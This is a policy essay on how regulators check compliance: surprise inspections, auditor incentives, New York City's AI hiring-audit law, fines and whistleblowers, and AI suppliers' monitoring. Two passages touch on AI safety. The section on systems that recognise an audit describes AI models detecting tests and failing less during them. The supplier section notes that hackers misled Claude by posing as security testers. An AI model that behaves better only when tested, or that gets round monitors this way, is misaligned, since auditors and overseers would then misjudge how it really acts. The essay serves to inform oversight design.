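Nursing home inspectors already arrive unannounced (Skinner and Stevenson, 2025, *Nursing Home Surveyor and Survey Team Characteristics Across States*). But federal rules allow no more than 15 months between routine inspections, so the manager of a home that hasn't had one for a year knows that inspectors will come soon. An inspection also lasts several days, so the manager can call in more staff after it starts.

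Surprise inspections lose much of their value when they follow a regular schedule. Suppose full staffing costs a care home an extra $1,000 a day. If the manager can guess the inspection date to within two weeks either way, looking compliant costs about $28,000 a year. If inspectors were equally likely to come on any day, the home would have to spend $365,000 a year to be sure of passing. A firm using AI may need even less warning, because it can change a setting in minutes.

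Payroll data avoids this problem because it covers every day, but it only helps if regulators use it. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department, studied data from 2018 and found that CMS wasn't using the daily figures to enforce its daily staffing minimums, which include eight hours of registered-nurse time. Of 12,862 nursing homes, 943 reported at least 30 days below one of the minimums.

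CMS did use the data for its public ratings, and in 2018 it began giving the lowest staffing rating to any home that reported no registered-nurse time on seven or more days in a quarter. The number of homes reporting days with no registered nurse then fell by 27 percent, while the number reporting days with some nurse time but less than eight hours rose by 7 percent. The inspector general reasonably saw this as an overall improvement. The shift also suggests that some homes did just enough to avoid the penalty, since one hour of a nurse's time kept a day from counting.

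Good records can also mislead if the regulator defines its measure badly. Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, examined the staff turnover rate that CMS calculates from payroll data. CMS leaves out anyone who worked fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days, to exclude people who only cover occasional shifts, but this also excludes new employees who quit within weeks. By 2022–2023 the rule excluded 45 percent of nursing hires, so a home that kept losing new staff could appear stable. When the researchers counted everyone, only 30 percent of homes stayed in the same tenth of the rankings. The broader measure predicted residents' health no better, though, so CMS's definition may matter more for judging the stability of a home's workforce than the quality of its care.

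### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments often save money by making firms hire private auditors. The auditor then has a reason to please the firm, which can hire somebody else next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential had to commission a yearly audit.

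The system had strict formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take all the required measurements, so auditors were presumably inventing some of the readings.

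The experiment covered 473 plants during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

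Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for the plants that weren't paying them. This suggests that the payment arrangement, rather than a few dishonest auditors, caused the false reports. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

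The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate effect, but it came from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. In response, the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study.

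A second part of the experiment raised government inspections from two to four a year at randomly chosen plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports preliminary results showing more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because a citation was still several steps away from a penalty. In a later paper they gave another reason. The regulator had been choosing which plants to visit and was fairly good at finding the worst, while the extra random visits mostly went to plants with smaller violations. An inspector with good information can therefore deter more by choosing whom to visit than by visiting at random.

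### Privacy assessors

American privacy orders have usually let the company hire its own assessor. The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to obtain a report from an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook allegedly engaged in some of the conduct that later led to a $5 billion penalty, and it discovered that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2018, the privacy lawyer Megan Gray pointed out that these assessments weren't audits in the usual sense, because assessors could rely on management's statements and test the company against goals it had set for itself.

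The 2019 order requires the assessor to gather its own evidence and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the agency said that the new assessor had found many gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program, and cited them when it proposed tougher restrictions. This is only one case, but it suggests that an assessor paid by the company can still find problems if the regulator controls the appointment and requires real testing. The order still lacks most of what Gujarat tried: random selection of the assessor, payment from a common fund and routine repeat tests.

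### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, relies on auditors the employer pays. Employers in the city may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

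The main figure in the summary is the *impact ratio*. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, which is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. Under a guideline called the four-fifths rule, federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.3, although a rejected applicant could use that number in a discrimination lawsuit.

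Whether the city's law covers a tool depends on how heavily the employer relies on it. The law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer that gives the software 40 percent of the weight, the interview 30 and experience 30 has to publish an audit, but it could change the weights to 30, 35 and 35 and use the same software without publishing one. No outsider can see the weights, and a busy recruiter may not follow them.

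In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits.

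These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law didn't cover it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

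Some employers were probably hiding bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Lawyers might well advise withholding a bad audit, since the fine for posting nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

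### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024.

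Fifty-three percent of these audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Cornell study, where nine of 386 ratios were low, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53 percent if even one is low. The newer collection was also larger.

Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and in several, most hadn't. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change the results. Suppose the example above had another 50 applicants who didn't state their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 150 women, or 27 percent, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced them all, it advanced 90 of 150, or 60 percent, and the ratio rises to 1.2.

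With this method, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the other applicants in race and sex, the share would be 28 percent. Either way, a reader can't safely treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a pass.

The law also lets auditors use data that has little to do with the employer. They may pool results from several companies that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably posted results from the same analyses. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. In one case, the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, which will be about equal for men and women however biased the real tool is.

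### The city's own checks

The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

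Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 32 companies the city checked came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had already published audits. A company that used a covered tool and posted nothing therefore faced little risk of enforcement unless somebody complained. But when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

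The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But it had hardly looked for violations, so its failure to find them is weak evidence that they weren't widespread. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to commit to investigating all the possible violations that the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but they also report the city's objections.

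The department has since become more ambitious. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became commissioner in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities. The department has more staff and a new data division, which helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The DoorDash dispute was about pay, which leaves much better records than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. City & State New York (2026) reports that the city also relies on its own agencies to report what AI they use.

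Local Law 144 may still have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Having to publish embarrassing audit results may deter some employers more than the fine does. But nobody can count the employers that stopped or, for the same reason, those that broke the law.

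### Layoffs and the AI checkbox

Since 2025, New York State has required employers to disclose whether layoffs are related to AI in the notices they must file before large cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the following year.

Employers do attribute job cuts to AI in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts across the United States, counted 142,393 such cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. New York's notices cover only large layoffs in one state, but it would be strange if none of those layoffs involved AI.

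Neither figure is very reliable. A company announcing layoffs to investors may prefer to blame AI because this sounds better than falling sales. The same company has no reason to volunteer that explanation to a labor department that might use it to justify new rules. Some employers may also not know whether AI was the cause. If a company buys customer-service software, loses a big client and then dismisses 200 people, its managers could disagree about the reason.

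Connecticut began asking a similar question in October 2026. California will start in July 2027 and will also have to publish quarterly totals from then. Answers about facts would be easier to check than answers about causes. A state could ask which AI systems the company had bought in the previous year and which tasks from the lost jobs those systems now perform. The company could still lie, but the state could check its reported purchases against its accounts.

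### Bills, logs and computing records

Firms using AI leave several kinds of record, and the payroll example suggests how to judge them. Payroll records are useful because the firm needs them anyway, they cover every day, and someone whose interests differ from the firm's would notice a mistake.

| Record | Who else might notice an error | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's own access logs | Usually nobody | Anything the firm deletes or never records |
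| Bills from an AI supplier | The supplier and financial auditors | What the firm used the AI for |
| A cloud company's computing records | The cloud company | The task, and work on the firm's own machines |

Access logs have the most detail, but the firm usually decides what to log and how long to keep it, so they are more like a self-report than like payroll records. An inspector could trust the logs more if the firm had to send a copy to a third party every day, before it knew which cases anyone would ask about.

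An AI supplier's bills are the closest equivalent to payroll records. Suppliers commonly charge businesses by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. Both sides have a reason to keep the count accurate, since the supplier wants to be paid for every token used and the firm doesn't want to pay for more. Suppose the invented insurer, which handles 200,000 claims a year, says it uses AI only to sort incoming mail. If this takes 500 tokens a claim, the insurer should need about 100 million a year. If reading a whole claim file and drafting a decision takes 20,000 tokens, doing so for every claim would take 4 billion. A bill for 4 billion tokens wouldn't prove that the AI decides claims, but the insurer would have to explain what the other 3.9 billion were for.

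The insurer might have a good explanation, such as a chatbot for customers, or it might be using the chatbot to hide claims work. Nursing homes' payroll filings address a similar problem by listing each worker's job. A regulator could likewise require the insurer to keep a separate billing account for claims work. Staff could still run claims through the wrong account, just as a home could list a cleaner as a nurse aide, but that would be a clear violation that an employee could report.

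Bills are much less useful when a firm pays a flat fee for unlimited use or runs a freely available model on its own computers. In the second case, the only outside records may be for hardware and electricity, which would reveal a large operation but probably not a few servers used to refuse claims. If the firm rents computers from a cloud company, that company's records are a little more useful because they show when the computers were busy. Heavy use all night, while the human reviewers were at home, would give an inspector a reason to investigate.

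Invoices would help the city enforce Local Law 144 by proving which employers had bought a hiring tool, so it would no longer have to guess who uses one. But an invoice could not show whether a recruiter gave the tool's score 40 percent of the weight or 30 percent.

### Systems that recognize an audit

All these records describe ordinary use, whereas a system that an auditor tests directly may behave differently during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust of cars in normal driving.

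Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. An AI model may behave differently without anybody intending it to, because language models can sometimes infer that they are being tested. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates how much this could distort an audit. Let *p* be the system's failure rate in real use, *d* the chance that it recognizes a test case, and *e* the share of failures that it avoids when it does. The auditor will then see a failure rate of

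*p* × (1 − *d* × *e*).

If an AI system gets 10 percent of real cases wrong, but recognizes 80 percent of test cases as tests and avoids 90 percent of its usual failures on those, an auditor will measure a failure rate of 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 2.8 percent. Under a legal limit of 5 percent, the system would pass even though its real failure rate is twice the limit. Adding more test cases would make the 2.8 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10 percent.

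deVadoss proposes drawing the test cases from real work. At the start of the year, the auditor would randomly choose 500 of the insurer's next 200,000 claims and publish an encrypted version of the list, which nobody can read yet and the auditor can't later change. The insurer and its AI would handle every claim without knowing which ones were on it. At the end of the year, the auditor would reveal the list and have experts reassess those 500 decisions. A system that gets 10 percent of claims wrong should then show about 50 mistakes.

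The insurer would have to hand over all its claim records before seeing the list, so that it couldn't repair the 500 files first. The experts would need to be independent of the insurer. Their review couldn't undo the harm to people whose claims it had wrongly refused. Checking how a system treats a small group would also be expensive. If 1 percent of claimants have a particular disability, a sample of 500 will include about five of them, and the auditor would need about 50,000 claims to find 500. So far deVadoss has tested the idea only on simulated data.

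## Penalties, complaints and incentives

An audit may prove that a firm broke the rules, but the firm has little financial reason to stop if the penalty is less than the cost of compliance. California's SB 947, which requires a person to corroborate dismissals based mainly on software, sets a penalty of $500 per violation. Properly reviewing a dismissal could easily cost $100 or more, so the law will deter violations only if enforcers catch a large share of them.

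### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to calculate this in 1968. Let *g* be what a firm gains from a violation, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that the firm gets caught and has to pay. A firm that cares only about money will comply if

*pF* > *g*.

Suppose a real review of a dismissal takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, so an employer saves $120 by skipping it. A $500 fine deters this only if *p*, the chance of being fined, exceeds 120 ÷ 500, or 24 percent. If *p* is 2 percent, the expected fine is $10, and the fine would have to exceed 120 ÷ 0.02, or $6,000, to deter the employer. The comparison is the same for a large employer, because its savings and its expected fines both rise with the number of dismissals.

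Becker pointed out that raising a fine is usually cheaper than catching more offenders. In an invented example, California employers make 10,000 such dismissals a year, and it costs the state $200 to examine one properly. If the fine is $500, the state has to examine about 2,400 dismissals to deter employers, which costs $480,000. If the fine is just over $6,000, it has to examine only 200 for the same deterrence, which costs $40,000.

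Some firms can't pay very large fines, courts may hesitate to impose them, and an honest employer that lost a record could owe as much as a deliberate cheat. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, although most of that research is about individuals, not companies.

The formula leaves out several reasons to comply. An employer may lose customers or job applicants because of bad publicity. Evidence of a violation may help a dismissed worker win a separate discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer far more than $500. Regulators are likely to watch an employer more closely once they have caught it. And many managers follow the law simply because it is the law. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington noted that American factories seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators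 rarely fined them.

A small fine can weaken that sense of duty. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when six Israeli day-care centers started fining parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centers dropped the fine, apparently because parents had begun to treat it as the price of extra childcare. Company lawyers don't usually think of fines as the price of breaking the law, but some employers might if the fine is only $500.

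### Three penalty scales

| Rule | Penalty | How it adds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 947 | $500 | Per violation, with no increase for repeat offenses |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Up to $500 at first, then $500 to $1,500 | Each day of illegal use counts separately, as does each missing notice |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | Authorities decide the amount in each case |

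The penalties in New York's hiring law look similar to SB 947's but add up much faster. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe up to $374,000, plus up to about $1.5 million if it also failed to notify 1,000 applicants. If an audit costs $20,000, a 6 percent chance of paying the full $374,000 would be enough to make the audit worthwhile, unless the employer feared that the results would help applicants sue.

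Employers have had little reason to think the chance was that high. Timko and Schmidt report that the state comptroller found that enforcement actions were rare and complaints extremely few. The city declined to investigate why so few people complained. Local Law 144 has therefore been weak so far more because of the low chance of a penalty (*p*) than because of the size of the fine (*F*).

Expectations may now be changing. WilmerHale tells companies to list their automated hiring tools before the city contacts them, and warns that the city's consumer and worker protection department is willing to hold individuals liable as well as companies. A firm decides whether to comply based on its estimate of *p*, so a credible announcement can have some effect before any fine, though the effect presumably fades if no fines follow.

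The EU's maximum fine is much higher. A company with €1 billion in revenue could owe up to €70 million, so a 2 percent chance of paying the maximum would outweigh a gain of up to €1.4 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a company with €5 million in revenue could owe at most €350,000. Actual fines may be much smaller. The Belgian mayor who misused email addresses could in theory have been fined up to €20 million under the GDPR, but paid €2,000. The AI Act has allowed fines for prohibited practices since August 2025, but many countries were late to name the authorities that would impose them, and no such fine seems to have become public.

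Nobody can owe a penalty under SB 947 before July 2027. Once the law takes effect, other remedies may threaten employers more than the $500 penalty. The enacted text on GovBuddy lets the Labor Commissioner order temporary relief during an investigation. If that kept an employee in the job for three months, it would cost the employer far more than $500. In court, public enforcers can also seek attorney's fees and punitive damages. The act oddly describes punitive damages as a kind of injunction, so judges will have to work out when they are available.

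### Agencies and their budgets

The Labor Commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce SB 947, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. All of them have other work. In 2024, California's state auditor reported that the Labor Commissioner's office took a median of 854 days to decide claims for unpaid wages, although the law allows 135. A dismissed worker who waited that long would probably have found another job by then.

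The labor office of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had 43 staff at the end of 2025, including 13 investigators, according to the department's *Worker Protection Metrics*. That year it received 2,494 complaints and opened 477 investigations, or about 37 per investigator. It closed 471 investigations, including 105 through settlements and 365 administratively, for example because the worker had stopped responding or there was too little evidence. The figures list complaints about sick leave, schedules and delivery work separately, but have no entry for AI hiring tools.

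The office obtained $44.4 million for workers and $4.1 million in penalties. About 80 percent of the workers' money came from one category of fast-food cases, so the total doesn't reflect what a typical complaint achieves. But the prospect of back pay gives workers a reason to report violations.

An applicant whose prospective employer never posted an audit has no unpaid wages to recover. Similarly, SB 947 doesn't give the dismissed worker any share of the $500. Both laws depend on complaints from people who have little to gain by making them.

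### Private lawsuits

An earlier version of SB 947 let workers or their unions sue for damages, including punitive damages, and attorney's fees, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That right was still in the bill when Mondaq published a guide for employers in June 2026, but it isn't in the final law. The right to sue was also removed from SB 7 before that bill reached Newsom, who vetoed it in 2025.

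The law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in SmarterArticles, said of the new laws that "workers can't sue," but California's Private Attorneys General Act may provide an exception. It lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many penalties in the Labor Code and keep part of the money. SB 947 is in the Labor Code and doesn't mention such suits, so someone will probably bring one.

Supporters of private suits argue that they raise *p* without a bigger public budget. Critics object mainly that lawyers choose cases for the money, which may have little to do with the harm. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, illustrates both points. Since 2008 it has let people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about recognizing faces in photos. But in 2023 the state's Supreme Court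 ruled that each fingerprint scan employees of the restaurant chain White Castle used to log in was a separate violation, after the company warned that it could then owe over $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once.

In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce a similar law, which took effect in 2009. The state brought its first case in 2022, against Facebook's owner, Meta, and settled it two years later for $1.4 billion. A public enforcer can therefore win more than private lawyers do, but companies in Texas faced no cases for 13 years. Illinois employers with a few hundred staff have had to worry about fingerprint lawsuits, while a state attorney general is unlikely to spend much time on employers of that size.

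As a compromise, SB 947 could let workers sue for a fixed sum per dismissal, perhaps a few thousand dollars, plus legal fees. This would limit employers' total liability while making a case worth bringing. It wouldn't help workers who never learn that software was involved.

### Whistleblowers

When human review is only nominal, the best witness is usually the reviewer. A manager who had to approve 50 dismissals in an afternoon knows that nobody checked them, even if the records show they were reviewed. SB 947 protects such a manager by forbidding retaliation against employees who allege a violation or cooperate with an investigation.

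But it doesn't offer a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Thirty percent of one SB 947 penalty would be $150, little compensation for risking a career. If the reviewer exposed 4,000 sham reviews, the penalties would total $2 million, and 30 percent would be $600,000. A reward would therefore be most useful against large employers, where one insider can report many violations.

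In hospitals, protection matters at an earlier stage, when a nurse decides whether to follow the software. AB 2575, which was vetoed, was meant to protect health workers who override AI. Hospital companies, health plans and technology groups lobbied against it for months, according to *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* by National Nurses United, the union that sponsored the bill.

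California already protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a nurse who overrides a software recommendation may not be reporting anything illegal. AB 2575 would have filled this gap. One version would have let workers complain to the Labor Commissioner and protected those who relied on the software as well as those who overrode it, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. But it would have banned only retaliation "based solely on" the override or the reliance. A hospital could have cited two late arrivals as a further reason for punishing a nurse, which would again have led to a dispute over the word "solely".

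Fear of retaliation also makes inspections less reliable. If nurses follow bad recommendations to avoid trouble, a low override rate will make the software look more accurate than it is.

### The Politico arbitration

A union can enforce its own contract without waiting for a public agency. In 2024, the news organization Politico agreed to limits on AI in its first contract with its journalists' union, the PEN Guild. The company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

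The union filed its first grievances that August, over two products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers, citing the journalists' work. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that both broke the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico hadn't given notice or bargained over either product. No editor had reviewed the summaries or the reports, and Politico left errors in the summaries uncorrected.

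Politico's leaders said they respected the decision, Press Gazette reports. After months of negotiation, the company agreed in May 2026 to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union's account mentions no compensation and no fine like the dockworkers' daily penalty. Report-Builder was apparently still available until the settlement, so for well over a year Politico could offer a product that broke the contract.

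The union still got further than most public enforcers of AI rules have, partly because the problems were easy to see. Anyone could read the summaries, and the people best able to spot the mistakes worked in the same newsroom. It was also easy to check whether Politico had given the union the required 60 days' notice. The union would have had more trouble if Politico had used AI privately to decide which reporters to promote.

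The notice requirement is likely to outlast some of the arbitrator's reasoning. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". He was judging products from 2024, and a company could argue that newer models make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to give notice and keep a person in charge.

Few workers have such a contract, since only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. SB 947 also lets unions give up its protections through a contract that explicitly waives the act, covers pay and working conditions, and protects workers from "algorithmic management", which the act doesn't define. A strong union could use the waiver to get better terms than the law provides, while a weak one might trade the protections for a pay rise.

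### Paying firms to keep people

Governments can also pay firms for the behavior they want. In 2022, Illinois began paying nursing homes a Medicaid bonus of up to $38.68 per resident per day, depending on how their staffing compared with their residents' needs. A home with 100 Medicaid residents could earn up to about $1.4 million a year. Earlier research, summarized in *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (Olenski, Shen and colleagues, 2026), found that nurse staffing rose by 12.2 percent.

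In their new study, they examined whether residents' health improved. They used about 2.6 million assessments of long-term residents from 2021 to 2023 to compare Illinois homes with many Medicaid residents to similar homes in other states and to Illinois homes with fewer Medicaid residents. Relative to the other states, the share of residents hospitalized within 90 days fell by 0.51 percentage points, or about 4 percent. The true effect could plausibly have been between almost nothing and twice that. A national program with the same effect would prevent about 6,100 hospitalizations a year.

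Residents also seemed to become much better at everyday activities such as dressing and eating, but some of this improvement may have come from changes in how the homes recorded residents' abilities. Suppose a home provides 3 hours of nursing per resident per day and its residents' recorded needs call for 4, so its staffing is 75 percent of the target. If it records the residents as more independent, lowering their recorded needs to 3.6 hours, its staffing rises to 83 percent of the target and it may earn a larger bonus without hiring anybody. Olenski and colleagues warn that they can't separate such changes in recording from real improvement. The hospitalization figures are more trustworthy because they come from Medicare claims and the bonus didn't depend on them.

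A bonus shifts the job of producing evidence from the state to firms, which have to show that they qualify. Under a system of fines, the state has to find the firms that broke the rule, and they have every reason to keep quiet. Firms that claim a bonus may exaggerate, but the state at least knows whose records to check.

The drawback of bonuses is their cost, which includes payments to firms that would have complied anyway. Suppose California paid employers $120 for each proper review of those 10,000 dismissals, and 6,000 would have received one without the payment. The state would spend $1.2 million to get 4,000 extra reviews, or $300 each. It would also have to inspect some of the reviews, because an employer could claim the money for one that took 20 seconds. Bonuses make more sense for nursing hours than for the quality of someone's judgment, because payroll records show the hours worked.

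California's new tax credit for local news is also based on something easy to count, the number of reporters a publisher employs. Merchant reports that publishers of original reporting can claim $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters, $15,000 for each additional one and $7,500 for each part-timer. A newsroom with 12 full-time and 4 part-time reporters would get $235,000. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, which campaigned for the law, told Merchant that it "literally changes the math of automation", because a publisher that replaces reporters with AI loses the credit.

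Publishers could claim the credit for other employees by calling them reporters, much as employers have called workers managers to avoid paying overtime. The higher rate for the first five reporters could also tempt a company to split into smaller outlets. One outlet with 20 full-time reporters would get $325,000, while four outlets with five each would get $400,000, unless the state counts related outlets together. The credit also doesn't ensure that reporters write the articles, since a publisher could employ five and have them post AI-written copy.

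The credit will also lose some of its effect as AI gets cheaper. If a reporter costs $80,000 a year and AI could do the same work for $65,000, a $20,000 credit makes the reporter cheaper. If the AI's price falls to $10,000, the credit would have to exceed $70,000.

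## Enforcement by AI suppliers

Politico's journalists needed 21 months to get two AI products shut down, but the company that supplied the AI could have cut Politico off in an afternoon if it had known about the breach and been willing to act. Most firms rent their AI from a few suppliers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often through a cloud company that resells the models. Requests usually run on computers controlled by the supplier or the cloud company, and whichever controls them can see some of what the customer is doing and stop serving it.

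### From the terms of use to suspension

AI suppliers first restrict how customers use their products through the terms of use in their contracts. Some of these terms resemble the task prohibitions that legislatures have passed. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in insurance, employment and credit without human review. The hypothetical insurer could breach its contract by letting the model refuse claims without human review, even in a state with no law against it.

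The supplier then has to know who the customer is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which studies controls that apply while a model is in use, distinguishes an authenticated account from the fuller identity checks that banks make. A supplier can link every request to an account and a payment method without knowing who owns the company behind them, although the new export rule on remote access gives some data centers a reason to find out. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a business customer.

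The next step is automated screening, in which software, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, checks requests and answers as they pass through and can block them or flag them for a person to read. Because misuse is rare, even a low error rate can mean that most flagged sessions are innocent. Suppose a supplier handles 10 million sessions a day and 1,000 of them involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else will flag 900 bad sessions and about 100,000 innocent ones. The supplier can't sensibly suspend everyone it flags, so somebody has to investigate the flagged sessions.

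Investigators read the flagged conversations and look for related accounts. To do this they need records, which suppliers don't keep for long. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google's standard period is 90 days. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude against about 30 organizations. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The hackers had relabeled their work to mislead the model itself, telling Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defenses.

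Finally, the supplier can slow an account, remove some of its features or close it. Closing an account takes effect immediately and doesn't require a court, but it harms the firm only as much as switching to another supplier does.

### What the supplier can see

The insurer's supplier receives the claim file, the insurer's instructions and the account details, and produces the draft refusal. It doesn't see whether an examiner opened the file, rewrote the draft or sent it out unread. An instruction to refuse every claim with a missing receipt would be revealing, but a request to draft a refusal letter looks the same whether a careful examiner or a script sent it. Even if the requests arrive all night, an examiner could still review the drafts properly the next morning.

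The supplier sees less when another company is in between. If the insurer buys claims software from a firm that rents the model, the supplier may see only the software firm's account, which could mix the work of 50 insurers.

Suppliers can enforce only some rules by looking at what customers ask their AI to do. A request for help with malicious code is often suspicious in itself. But a breach of OpenAI's rule on human review happens after the answer has left OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI would generally have to ask the customer how it used the answer.

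### One model, two products

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programs. The two cost the same, but Mythos customers must also supply information about themselves and their work.

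The first version of Fable, released in June 2026, passed blocked queries to a weaker model, and its safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic. Passing queries on makes false alarms less disruptive, because a biology student whose harmless question gets flagged still receives an answer. The 5 percent figure doesn't measure how many of those sessions involved misuse, or how much misuse the safeguards missed.

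The arrangement combines the two kinds of rule by limiting what most customers can get from the model and lifting some of those limits for an approved use. It is useful for skills such as finding security holes, which the supplier can make available to a hospital's security team but not to an anonymous account.

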